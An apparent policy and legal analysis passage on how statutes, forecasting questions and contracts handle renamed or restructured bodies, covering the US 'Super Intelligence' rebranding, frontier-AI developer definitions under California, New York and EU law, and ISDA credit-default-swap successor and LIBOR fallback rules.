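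Only Congress can change the statute, and it may not want to. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, said that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model at or near superintelligence, not for AI in general. Giella reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order the day after Trump's telling state agencies to keep using "AI" regardless of the federal term. Federal and California reports can now use different terms for the same model.

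Federal usage is inconsistent. Giella found that the State Department calls Pax Silica, its program on the AI supply chain, an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then writes "AI" four times further down the page. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency updated the day after the order, still links to an "AI Risk Management Framework". The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* applies the new term retroactively. It lists a July 2025 order as "The American SI Stack", although the order's title refers to the "American AI Technology Stack". A lawyer who searches the official record for the website's wording won't find the order. The record has not changed, and the Federal Register still lists a June 2026 order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

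### Texts that use the word "superintelligence"

Before the order, "superintelligence" in the field mostly meant a hypothetical system far more capable than people. Guy Zidkia, a technology executive whom Giella interviewed, defines it as intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has adopted the government's spelling but not its definition. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond reserves the term for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions". The White House's definition therefore covers a spam filter, while Hammond's and Zidkia's do not. An agent that outdoes experts in mathematics and programming but fails at most other jobs would meet Hammond's definition but not Zidkia's.

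Spelling doesn't reliably show which meaning a writer intends. The order uses two capitalized words, and the industry normally uses one word. But on October 8 the White House announced a Southeast Regional Superintelligence Computing Consortium, using the industry's spelling, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt among founding members of Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium* (2026).

 

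The renaming makes a forecasting question such as "Will the US government use superintelligence before 2030?" harder to resolve. The Energy Department has already announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", so a literal reader could answer Yes. If the author wrote the question before September 2026, they cannot have meant the government's new term, and a sensible adjudicator would ignore that usage. If they wrote it later, the adjudicator has less evidence of what they meant. Automated resolvers that trust snippets from search results are especially likely to get such questions wrong.

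Officials' remarks are another source of false evidence. Hendrix (2026) recounts an example in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* On November 13, while a telecommunications failure was keeping all US flights on the ground, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be responsible. Mullin replied "We call it 'SI' around here" and added that nobody could rule anything out. A report that a cabinet member had not ruled out Super Intelligence as the cause would be accurate, but it would mislead most readers, who would not realize that he was using the term for AI in general.

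The order can also make events that did happen harder to find. Suppose the question is whether the Energy Department will publish "an AI strategy" in 2027, and the department publishes an "SI strategy". The answer should be Yes, but a search for the old term might find nothing. A researcher who counts federal documents that mention "artificial intelligence" would see a steep drop after September 2026 even if agencies were doing more with AI.

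For contracts, the date and the parties matter most. A contract might let a cloud company stop supplying a customer that "develops superintelligence". If the two signed in 2025, a court would look for what they meant then, and the order would be irrelevant. If a federal agency signs a contract with the same clause in 2027, it may use "Super Intelligence" for every kind of AI in its other paperwork, and the supplier could argue that a simple prediction tool triggers the clause. A court would probably reject such an absurd reading, but the customer would still have to pay for the lawsuit. The parties could prevent the dispute by adding two sentences, one defining the word by what the system can do and the other stating that government terminology does not affect the definition.

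Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). In the government's new vocabulary, a ban on Super Intelligence would be a ban on all AI. Legislation usually defines its terms, so the risk of confusion is greater in headlines, short pledges and petitions, which rarely do.

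### How public law follows a renamed body

Governments reorganize often enough that their lawyers have standard clauses for it. A savings clause in a US reorganization statute keeps existing decisions and duties in force when responsibility moves to another body. The Homeland Security Act of 2002, which combined all or part of 22 agencies into one department, has a typical set:

- Orders, rules, permits, agreements, grants and contracts continue on their own terms until somebody with authority changes them.
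- Pending applications and proceedings continue.
- Lawsuits continue as if the reorganization had not happened.
- References to a transferred agency in earlier statutes, executive orders and rules count as references to the new department or to its "corresponding organizational units or functions".

The last provision is useful when an agency's work is split up. The Act abolished the Immigration and Naturalization Service and divided its work among three bodies, one for visas and citizenship applications, one for enforcement inside the country and one for the border. A reader of an older law has to work out which of the old agency's functions the law concerned and find the body that now performs that function. The provision turns a reference by name into a reference by function, so nobody has to rewrite hundreds of laws.

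The UK can do much of this without a new statute. Under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975, the government can move functions from one minister to another by an Order in Council, a formal order made by the monarch on ministers' advice. The order can transfer property, rights and liabilities, and can substitute the new minister for the old one in contracts and court cases. If only a minister's title changes, an order can put the new title into existing laws and contracts. Many British statutes avoid the problem by giving powers to "the Secretary of State", which legally means any senior minister of that rank. When the government created the AI Security Institute's current parent department in 2023, the department's new minister could use many of these powers immediately.

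Rules of this kind also cover individual office-holders. When a US official who is party to a federal lawsuit in an official capacity leaves office, the successor automatically takes their place and the case continues.

### Why the US institute had less protection

Congress never created the AI Safety Institute by law, so its 2025 reorganization involved no statute and no savings clause. Lutnick could change its name and duties without asking Congress, and a later secretary could close it the same way. Trump had already revoked the 2023 executive order whose tasks the institute supported, on his first day back in office. No general rule requires a reader to read "US AI Safety Institute" in an old document as a reference to the center.

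The US AI Safety Institute's place inside NIST gave its agreements with companies some protection when it was renamed in 2025. An office inside NIST is not a legal person, so the party to the agreements is presumably the government, acting through NIST or the Commerce Department, and that party did not change. But the agreements are voluntary, and the government and the companies were free to renegotiate them without telling the public what they had given up.

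Congress has made other AI bodies more secure by establishing them in statute. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) provides for a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, an advisory committee and an AI center at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Trump's order cannot change their legal names, and no secretary can repeal the sections that create them. But a statute does not guarantee money, staff or attention, so a president can still leave such a body with little to do.

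The center might yet get a statute. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would set up a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The strongest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let CAISI limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities and require developers to keep meaningful human oversight. NIST already uses another name for CAISI on its page, so the final text should cover the center "under any name" and include a clause on successors. Without that clause, a company could contest a limit by arguing that the wrong body had imposed it.

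### A test for successor bodies

Where no statute decides the matter, a drafter can list what made the old body worth naming and ask whether the new one still has it. Four features matter for a body that tests AI:

- Functions: does it do the work that the text relies on?
- Access: does it see the same kinds of models at the same stage, including before release?
- Powers: can it require or stop at least as much as the old body could?
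- Independence: can it report bad results even if the developer or a senior official would rather it did not?

Functions and access should be essential, because a body that does no testing, or sees only finished products, cannot replace one that examined unreleased models. Both are fairly easy to measure. For example, a text could require the new body to have evaluated unreleased models from at least two leading developers in the past year. If powers or independence have declined, an adjudicator should decide whether the text depended on them.

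| Feature | Change from the institute to the center | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Tests for national security risks continued; the broader safety role shrank | Pass for testing, doubtful for safety guidance |
| Access | From two developers to five, with weakened safeguards on some models and classified testing | Pass |
| Powers | Voluntary agreements before and after | Pass, from a low starting point |
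| Independence | Under the commerce secretary before and after, but now with a duty to promote US technology abroad | Doubtful |

The center is therefore the institute's successor for a text about testing. The question "Will the US AI Safety Institute test a leading model before its release in 2027?" should resolve according to whether the center does so. The center is less clearly the successor for a text that relies on the institute's candor, such as a contract that lets a customer withdraw if the institute reports a serious fault in an American model. The center may well publish such a report, but doing so would be in some tension with its duty to secure US dominance of international standards.

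The same test gives a clearer answer for the auditors whom the Force wants developers to hire. If the center stopped testing and the auditors did all of its work with the same access to unreleased models, they would meet the criteria for functions and access. But the developers would choose and pay them, and the government might learn only what the developers agreed to share. No body would then succeed the center under a promise to let the government test a model, even if every model went through the same tests.

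## Laws that define a developer by what it does

Laws on advanced AI in California, New York and the European Union identify developers by what they do, mainly by how much computing power they use to train a model. Changing a company's name therefore doesn't affect whether these laws cover it. The laws are harder to apply after a split or sale, because the company that trained a model may no longer own it or earn money from it.

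### California's two thresholds

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer by the models it trains. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Any person that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, is a frontier developer, and "person" in law usually includes companies. A frontier developer is large if it "together with its affiliates" had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

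"Affiliate" has its usual meaning of anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. SB 53 doesn't define control or say what percentage of shares amounts to it, but the power to appoint a company's directors would almost certainly count, which would make the OpenAI Foundation an affiliate of OpenAI's business. Elon Musk controlled both xAI and SpaceX before one bought the other, so SpaceX's revenue already counted toward the $500 million threshold for xAI, and the acquisition didn't change xAI's size under this law.

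Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. These penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that skips its transparency report breaks the law but faces no penalty under that provision.

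### New York's lost clause on buyers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its current definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), match California's almost word for word, including both thresholds and the definition of "affiliate". Illinois has the same thresholds in a law signed in July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, so a gap in this wording affects all three states.

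The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such models. If a developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the buyer became the large developer and took on the Act's duties.

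Amendments signed on March 27, 2026, removed the clause that made a buyer the developer. Hochul had complained in a signing memorandum that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and had agreed on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the Act with California's law. They came in New York State Senate bill S. 8828, which repealed the whole 2025 article and replaced it with a new one. New York probably dropped the clause because California's law had nothing like it. Hochul's complaint about vagueness is a less likely reason, because the clause was one of the most specific sentences in the bill.

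S. 8828 requires large frontier developers to register by filing a disclosure statement with an office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The statement must give every name under which the developer does business. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of the developer or did so in the previous five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". Registration has already opened, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

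The register should make renamed companies easy to trace. If SpaceX's AI business uses both "xAI" and "SpaceXAI", New York will have both names on file. The renewal requirement should also alert the state when a model's ownership changes, but the new owner takes on the Act's duties only if it meets the definition of a developer.

One part of the Act still depends on organizational form. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that New York, unlike California, exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. A university that moved its model into a start-up would lose the exemption, and a company that moved a project into a university could try to claim it.

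### Providers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is the person or body that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This definition applies regardless of the provider's revenue or home country, and whether or not it charges for the model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This threshold is only an indication. A model that took 10²⁴ operations to train but can only transcribe speech is not covered.

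Providers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties, including risk assessments, incident reports and cybersecurity. A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do once training passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it, so notice may be due before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones despite passing the threshold, but it must supply the evidence and follow the stricter rules until the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

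Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes this threshold as an indicator of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the model has systemic risk and the modifier can't estimate the original computing power, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases and limits their duties to the modification, according to its *General FAQ*. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the one-third test does not apply to the original provider. The Commission considers further training by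 that provider, or on its behalf, to produce the same model, however much computing power it takes.

The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. None of the July 2026 amendments (the Digital Omnibus) listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) concerns these definitions.

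### A developer that splits in two

Suppose a developer earns $700 million a year and has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. On January 1, 2027, it moves its sales staff and customer contracts into a new company with the same controlling owner. The old company continues to train models. During 2027 the sales company collects $700 million from customers and pays the training company $100 million to use its models. In 2028 the training company sells its model, with all rights, to an unrelated firm that has revenue of $5 million and has never trained a frontier model.

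The table shows who is a large frontier developer under the definitions that California and New York share.

| Time | If each company's revenue counted separately | With the affiliate rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, before the split | The developer, with $700 million | The same |
| 2027, after the split | The training company, because it earned $700 million in 2026 | The same |
| 2028, before the sale | Nobody: the training company earned $100 million in 2027, and the sales company has trained nothing | The training company, with at least $700 million |
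| 2028, after the sale | Nobody | The training company, but it no longer owns the model |

Without the affiliate rule, the split would take a year to work. It would not work at all if the old company kept the customers and a new company did the training, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. The old company would remain a frontier developer with $700 million in revenue. To avoid the law, the owner would have to move the sales business out of the old company, as in the example.

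The affiliate rule defeats this plan but leaves some questions open. The combined revenue is $800 million if the payment between the two companies counts and $700 million if it doesn't. Both figures exceed the threshold, but if customers had paid only $450 million, the law would apply only if the payment counted. The rule combines the companies' revenue but not their duties. The sales company is still not a frontier developer, so it needs no framework of its own. It might argue that nobody "deploys" the model when customers get it, since SB 53 defines deploying as making a model available to a "third party" and the training company supplied only a sister company. A court would probably reject that argument, because the Act requires courts to construe it liberally.

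A spin-off is a more serious problem. If the developer has thousands of shareholders, none of them in control, it can give them the shares in the sales company directly. The two companies then start with identical owners, but no one controls both, so they may not be affiliates. New York's definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could argue that the two companies together are one developer. SB 53 does not define "person".

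After the sale, the training company's framework has to cover only its own frontier models, which arguably no longer include the one it sold. The buyer is not a frontier developer in either state because it has never trained a frontier model, and it would not be one even if its revenue were $50 billion. Under New York's 2025 bill, the buyer would have become the large developer whatever its revenue. Ordinary successor law is unlikely to transfer the seller's obligations to the buyer, because this is an asset purchase.

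The split makes little difference in the EU, where revenue is irrelevant and one of the two companies must still place the model on the market. The sale does create a gap, because the buyer did not develop the model and, if it was already available in the EU, did not place it on the market either. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. The buyer would clearly become a provider if it modified the model using more than 10²⁶ operations, a third of the original amount. If it only kept selling the model, the Commission would have to argue that it had taken over the seller's role as provider, even though the definition of a provider does not mention buying a finished model.

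### Ways to fall outside the thresholds

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as the technology improves. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations now, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A law written for a few leading developers could then cover many ordinary ones, although the revenue threshold would exempt the smaller ones from most of the obligations.

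Better algorithms cause the opposite error, because they let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

Developers can also shift computing power to uses the law doesn't count. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. New York's 2025 bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing power for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The current Act has no such rule, so a distilled model is covered only if its own training passes 10²⁶ operations. The Act also doesn't count the computing power a model uses to work through a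 problem after training, even if it makes the answers much better.

Suppose two companies divide the training of a model. The first uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations and sells the model to the second, an unrelated company, which uses another 0.5 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning. The total of 1.3 × 10²⁶ makes it a frontier model under California's SB 53. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and neither company did so alone. The second company is covered only if the first company's operations count toward its total. SB 53 supports that reading by including the original training run, but it doesn't specify whether the developer must have done that run itself. Even if the two companies were affiliates, the law would combine only their revenue, not their computing power. The second company's status is clearer under the EU's test. It becomes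 a provider because it used about 63% as much computing power as the first, and the threshold is a third.

US legislators have recognized that modified models complicate the definition of a developer. An amendment in the Illinois General Assembly provided that an unaffiliated person who modifies a frontier model can be its developer, and that the original trainer is not the developer of the modified version. The bill's engrossed text does not include those sentences. Under New York Governor Hochul's memorandum, the original developer might still report incidents involving a model that an unaffiliated company had modified, but could describe the limits of its knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

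Revenue is a poor measure of a new company's resources. A start-up could raise $10 billion from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and stay below the threshold because it has sold nothing. If it made its first sales in January 2028 and earned $3 billion that year, it would become a large frontier developer only in January 2029. New York's original test would have covered it once it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power. *The Frontier Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines spending on AI development in a way that would also suit such a test, since it includes training and evaluation costs however the company accounts for them.

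Even a perfect threshold would not bind a new developer to an earlier developer's promises. If a lab has promised to pause training and some of its engineers leave to start a new company, that company must publish a framework once it becomes a large frontier developer, but the framework does not have to include a promise to pause.

### Updating the rules

A law can let regulators update an outdated threshold without passing a new law. The European Commission can adjust the thresholds for systemic risk, or add benchmarks to them, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It planned to review the compute threshold in 2026 but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

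State officials have less power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act and, from 2028, use its annual reports to recommend changes. It probably can't change the 10²⁶ threshold by rule, because the number is in the statute.

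Laws need an anti-avoidance rule to deal with splits and divided training runs. Such a rule lets a regulator disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to escape the law. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a general one, though the affiliate definition and New York's "acting in concert" language cover some of these arrangements. In the EU, a provider can't avoid responsibility for further training by hiring a contractor, because the Commission counts work done on the provider's behalf as part of the same model.

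Rules like these make it harder for honest companies to know whether a law will apply to them, which developers need to know early because they plan large training runs well in advance. Companies also reorganize because of taxes and debts, as xAI's mergers show. If the law depended on the purpose of a reorganization, regulators would have to prove a motive, and companies would need legal advice about AI rules for changes that have nothing to do with AI. California's legislature told the department to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. These preferences are sensible but favor fixed numbers, which are the easiest rules to plan around.

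The EU's presumption is a good compromise. The 10²⁵ threshold gives providers a clear starting point, and a provider that disagrees can present evidence about its model's actual capabilities. The stricter duties apply until the Commission decides, so the provider gains nothing by prolonging the dispute. If the Commission accepts the evidence, the provider must notify the Commission again when the facts change substantially. The drawbacks are that officials have to assess each case, and that a provider that is right about its model must still follow the stricter rules while it waits for a decision.

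### A safety framework after an acquisition

California and New York require a large frontier developer to comply with the current version of its own framework. If the developer is acquired, what happens to the framework depends first on whether the developer still exists as a legal entity.

If the buyer purchases the developer's shares, or uses a reverse triangular merger as SpaceX did with xAI, the developer still exists and must still follow its framework. But the new owner can direct it to write a weaker one. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities and protects unreleased models from theft, but leaves most of the substance to the developer. If the developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days after the change, but no official has to approve either.

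A buyer that wants laxer rules would take a greater risk by leaving the old framework online and ignoring it than by publishing the new rules. A large developer can incur a penalty both for breaking its framework and for making a materially false statement about complying with it. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but they give the buyer some reason to publish its laxer rules, which a voluntary pledge does not.

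If the developer merges into the buyer and ceases to exist, the buyer probably inherits any penalties for past violations. The developer's framework is less likely to last, because the buyer needs a framework for all its frontier models, including those it has just acquired, and may already have one. For example, if a lab that promises outside testing of every model merges into a company that promises it only for some, the company could apply its own framework to all the models. In an asset purchase, the old framework stays with the seller, and a buyer that has never trained a frontier model doesn't need a framework.

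An acquisition can also turn a voluntary framework into a binding one. Suppose a start-up with $20 million in revenue has trained a frontier model and published a framework that the law did not require. If Google bought the start-up, Google's revenue would count too, and the start-up would become a large frontier developer, apparently on the day the deal closed. If Google later sold the start-up to its own staff, the framework might become voluntary again at once, or only after a year if a court decided that Google's revenue from the preceding year still counted.

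## Financial contracts that outlived the rates and companies they named

Financial contracts often last for years, so their drafters have had to plan for companies that split up and interest rates that nobody publishes any more. In 2014 the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, published a definition of "Successor" based on where a company's debts go when it splits or merges. In 2020 ISDA published rules for replacing LIBOR, an interest rate used in more than $200 trillion of contracts worldwide, according to the U.S. Congress's *Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act of 2021* (2021).

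ISDA wrote the definition for credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the company goes bankrupt, misses a payment or suffers another listed "credit event". The company, which ISDA calls the reference entity, is not a party to the contract. After a credit event, an auction normally sets the market value of the company's debt, and the seller pays the difference between that and the full value. On a $10 million contract, the seller pays $6 million if the auction price is 40% of the full value.

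If the reference entity moves its bonds and loans to another company, the contract may end up insuring a company with no debt to default on. Traders call such a contract orphaned.

### How the contract follows the debt

J.P. Morgan's *Credit Linked Provisions for Certificates*, a set of contract terms that closely tracks ISDA's text, counts the bonds and loans outstanding immediately before a transfer, except those between the company and its affiliates. Another company succeeds to a debt if it becomes liable for it, or issues its own debt in exchange, and the original company is no longer liable as borrower or guarantor. The main rules are:

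- A company that takes 75% or more of the debt is the sole successor.
- If no company takes that much, each one that takes more than 25% is a successor. The original company also stays in the contract if it keeps more than 25%.
- If no company takes more than 25%, the contract stays with the original company. If the original company has ceased to exist, the contract moves to whoever took the most.

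Suppose a buyer has $10 million of protection on a company that splits in two, with firm A taking 80% of the debt and firm B taking 20%. Firm A is the sole successor, so the whole contract now insures A's debt, and the buyer receives nothing if B defaults.

If A and B each take 50%, both are successors and the contract splits into two $5 million parts. If B then defaults and the auction price is 40%, the seller pays $3 million, and the $5 million of protection on A continues.

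When the contract divides, it divides equally, whatever the successors' shares of the debt. If A has 70% of the debt and B has 30%, each still gets $5 million of the contract. At 75–25, the whole contract moves to A. The rule is crude, but two traders with the same figures will get the same answer.

A company might stay below a threshold by moving its debt in stages. If public information shows a plan for a series of transfers, the rules add them together.

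The rules also normally ignore a transfer that took effect more than 90 days before somebody asked for a ruling on it. This look-back period prevents a forgotten transaction from suddenly changing what a contract insures, but it relies on traders to notice transfers in time.

### The committees that decide

Until 2009, the buyer of a credit default swap had to notify the seller that a credit event had occurred, and the seller could dispute it. Many firms had bought protection from one trader and sold it to another, so one dispute could hold up a chain of payments. Five regional determinations committees now decide for the whole market whether a credit event has occurred. Anyone with a standard contract can submit a question, and if the committee takes it up, its ruling binds everyone with a standard contract on the same company.

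ISDA's *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), an independent review by the law firm Linklaters, counted 142 questions put to the committees in five years. The committees answered about 20% of them within a week and 57% within 30 days. Some decisions need 80% of the votes. If a committee falls short, three independent experts decide, which had happened only four times by the time of the review.

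Complicated cases can take much longer. The German retailer Metro AG split on July 12, 2017, but the committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa did not rule until February 15, 2018. According to the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2018), there was no successor, and contracts stayed with the original company under its new name, CECONOMY.

The committees' main weakness is that their members trade the contracts they rule on. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists eight banks and three investment firms as voting members of most committees. The ISDA review quotes the legal scholar Dan Awrey, who called this "an obvious and potentially fatal structural flaw". The reviewers found broad agreement that the committees generally reach the right result, although nine of the organizations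 they consulted were committee members. The reviewers still considered conflicts of interest the greatest risk to the system, because traders must be able to see that members' own positions don't affect the outcome.

Reform has begun, and a governance committee of 18 firms now votes on rule changes after at least 30 days of public consultation, according to Mondo Visione. ISDA (2026) announced in June that S&P Global Market Intelligence would administer the determinations committees, and that these would move toward decision-makers who do not trade in the market. The determinations committees can also outlast their members, because ISDA's *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2023) set out how to replace members and the secretary. The forecasting questions that rely on a "resolution council" in 2050 include no such procedure.

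### Names that move separately from debts

The rules don't depend on companies' names, which is useful because companies sometimes swap them. On July 1, 2025, the French company Iliad Holding transferred its obligations, including about €4.7 billion of notes, to another company in its group. Nine days later, the old company changed its name to Maya, and the new one took the name Iliad Holding. In the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Maya S.A.S* (2025), the EMEA committee distinguished the two companies by their numbers in the Paris company register and ruled that the new Iliad Holding was the sole successor.

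In that case the name and the debt went to the same company, but at the Royal Bank of Scotland they were separated. According to RBS, The Royal Bank of Scotland plc became NatWest Markets Plc on April 30, 2018, and Adam & Company plc took the old name. Most of the bank's personal and commercial business went to Adam & Company or to National Westminster Bank. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *EMEA DC Statement June 15 2018* (2018) names NatWest Markets and National Westminster Bank as the two successors for contracts on the bank's senior debt, which is repaid before its subordinated debt. The company that had taken the name "The Royal Bank of Scotland plc" was therefore not a successor for those contracts.

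The committee found no successor for contracts under the 2014 rules on the bank's subordinated debt. These rules can count a bank's senior and subordinated debt separately because of cases like that of the Spanish lender Bankia. Macfarlanes' *Implementation of the New 2014 ISDA Credit Derivative Definitions* describes how Bankia took its parent's senior debt but only a small part of the subordinated debt, and that part expired soon afterwards. If rules count all debt together, a contract on subordinated debt can follow the senior debt to a company that has no subordinated debt left.

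### A gap in the look-back period

Ziggo Bond Finance was a Dutch company that borrowed money for the telecommunications group VodafoneZiggo. It had issued notes totaling $1.025 billion and €400 million. A sister company, Ziggo Bond Company, took over all of them on March 8, 2018. On December 30, Ziggo Bond Finance merged into a third company and ceased to exist. A request for a ruling took effect on January 9, 2019.

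By then the debt transfer was ten months old, so the 90-day rule excluded it. The December merger was recent enough, but Ziggo Bond Finance had no debt left for a successor to take on. Buyers feared their contracts were orphaned, according to Creditflux's *Ziggo CDS protection buyers get a lift as DC votes for successor* (2019).

Under the 2014 definitions, the 90-day limit does not apply to a "Universal Successor", a company that assumes all the obligations of one that has ceased to exist or is being dissolved. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *EMEA DC Statement 21 January 2019* (2019) explains how the committee applied this exception to Ziggo. The company that took on the debt was not the one that later absorbed Ziggo Bond Finance, but the wording did not require them to be the same.

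The word "all" was harder to apply. At the end of 2017, Ziggo Bond Finance owed €283,000 besides the notes, about 0.022% of what it owed on them, and some tax bills might not have transferred. The committee refused to read "all" as "all or substantially all", because traders would then argue over how much was substantial. Instead, it decided to disregard negligible amounts. Fourteen members voted that Ziggo Bond Company was the successor, according to the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2019).

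Contracts under ISDA's 2003 definitions had no such exception, so the committee found no successor for them. Two buyers who insured the same debt could therefore have got opposite results because their contracts used different editions of the rules. ISDA had tried to prevent this in 2014 with a protocol, a document that updates a firm's existing contracts with every other firm that signs it. ISDA's *Frequently Asked Questions 2014 Credit Derivatives Definitions & Standard Reference Obligations* (2014) warned that firms that didn't sign might find their old contracts harder to trade. Most of those firms' contracts stayed on the 2003 text unless both parties agreed to change them.

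The exception allowed the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees to identify a universal successor eight months after an Italian merger (*Pachelbel Bidco SpA*, 2026), but it does not cover partial transfers. If a company moves 60% of its debt and nobody asks for a ruling within 90 days, the contract stays with the original company, which kept only 40%.

### Replacing LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, estimated what large banks paid to borrow from one another, based on figures from a panel of banks. A loan might charge "three-month LIBOR plus 2%". After some banks left the panel, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority announced in July 2017 that the remaining banks had agreed to keep providing figures only until the end of 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulations Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act*.

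Many contracts had a fallback clause for days when LIBOR was unavailable, but these clauses suited a short interruption better than a permanent end. Some called for a poll of banks or for another rate based on LIBOR (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2022). A poll was unlikely to work when banks no longer wanted to supply figures, and a rate based on LIBOR would disappear with it. Other clauses would have turned a variable rate into a fixed one, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act*. If the last published rate was 5%, a borrower might have to keep paying interest based on 5% for 20 years, even if market rates fell to 2%.

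ISDA published new fallbacks on October 23, 2020, and they took effect on January 25, 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's copy of the protocol. A supplement added them to new contracts, and the protocol added them to existing contracts between firms that signed it. More than 13,500 firms had signed it by March 2021, according to Mayer Brown's *What The FCA's Announced Index Cessation Event Means For The 13,500+ Adherents* (2021).

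The trigger was a public statement, so traders did not have to judge for themselves whether LIBOR had ended. Skadden (2020) lists three kinds of statement: LIBOR's administrator could announce that it had stopped or would stop publishing the rate permanently, the authorities could announce the same thing, or LIBOR's regulator could declare that the rate was no longer representative. The third kind covered the case where LIBOR was still published but no longer measured the market.

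The fallback for dollar LIBOR was the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), compounded over the same period as the LIBOR rate it replaced. SOFR is a median of the rates on actual overnight loans backed by US government debt. These loans are safer for the lender, so SOFR is normally lower than LIBOR, and a simple switch would have moved money from lenders to borrowers. To prevent this, ISDA added a spread adjustment, which Mondaq's *Implementation Date for ISDA IBOR Fallbacks Protocol Approaches* defines as the median difference between the two rates over the five years before the trigger.

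Suppose compounded SOFR is 4.3% and the median difference was 0.25 percentage points. The contract then uses a rate of 4.55%, and quarterly interest on $100 million is about $1.14 million. Without the adjustment, it would be $1.075 million, and the lender would lose $62,500 every quarter.

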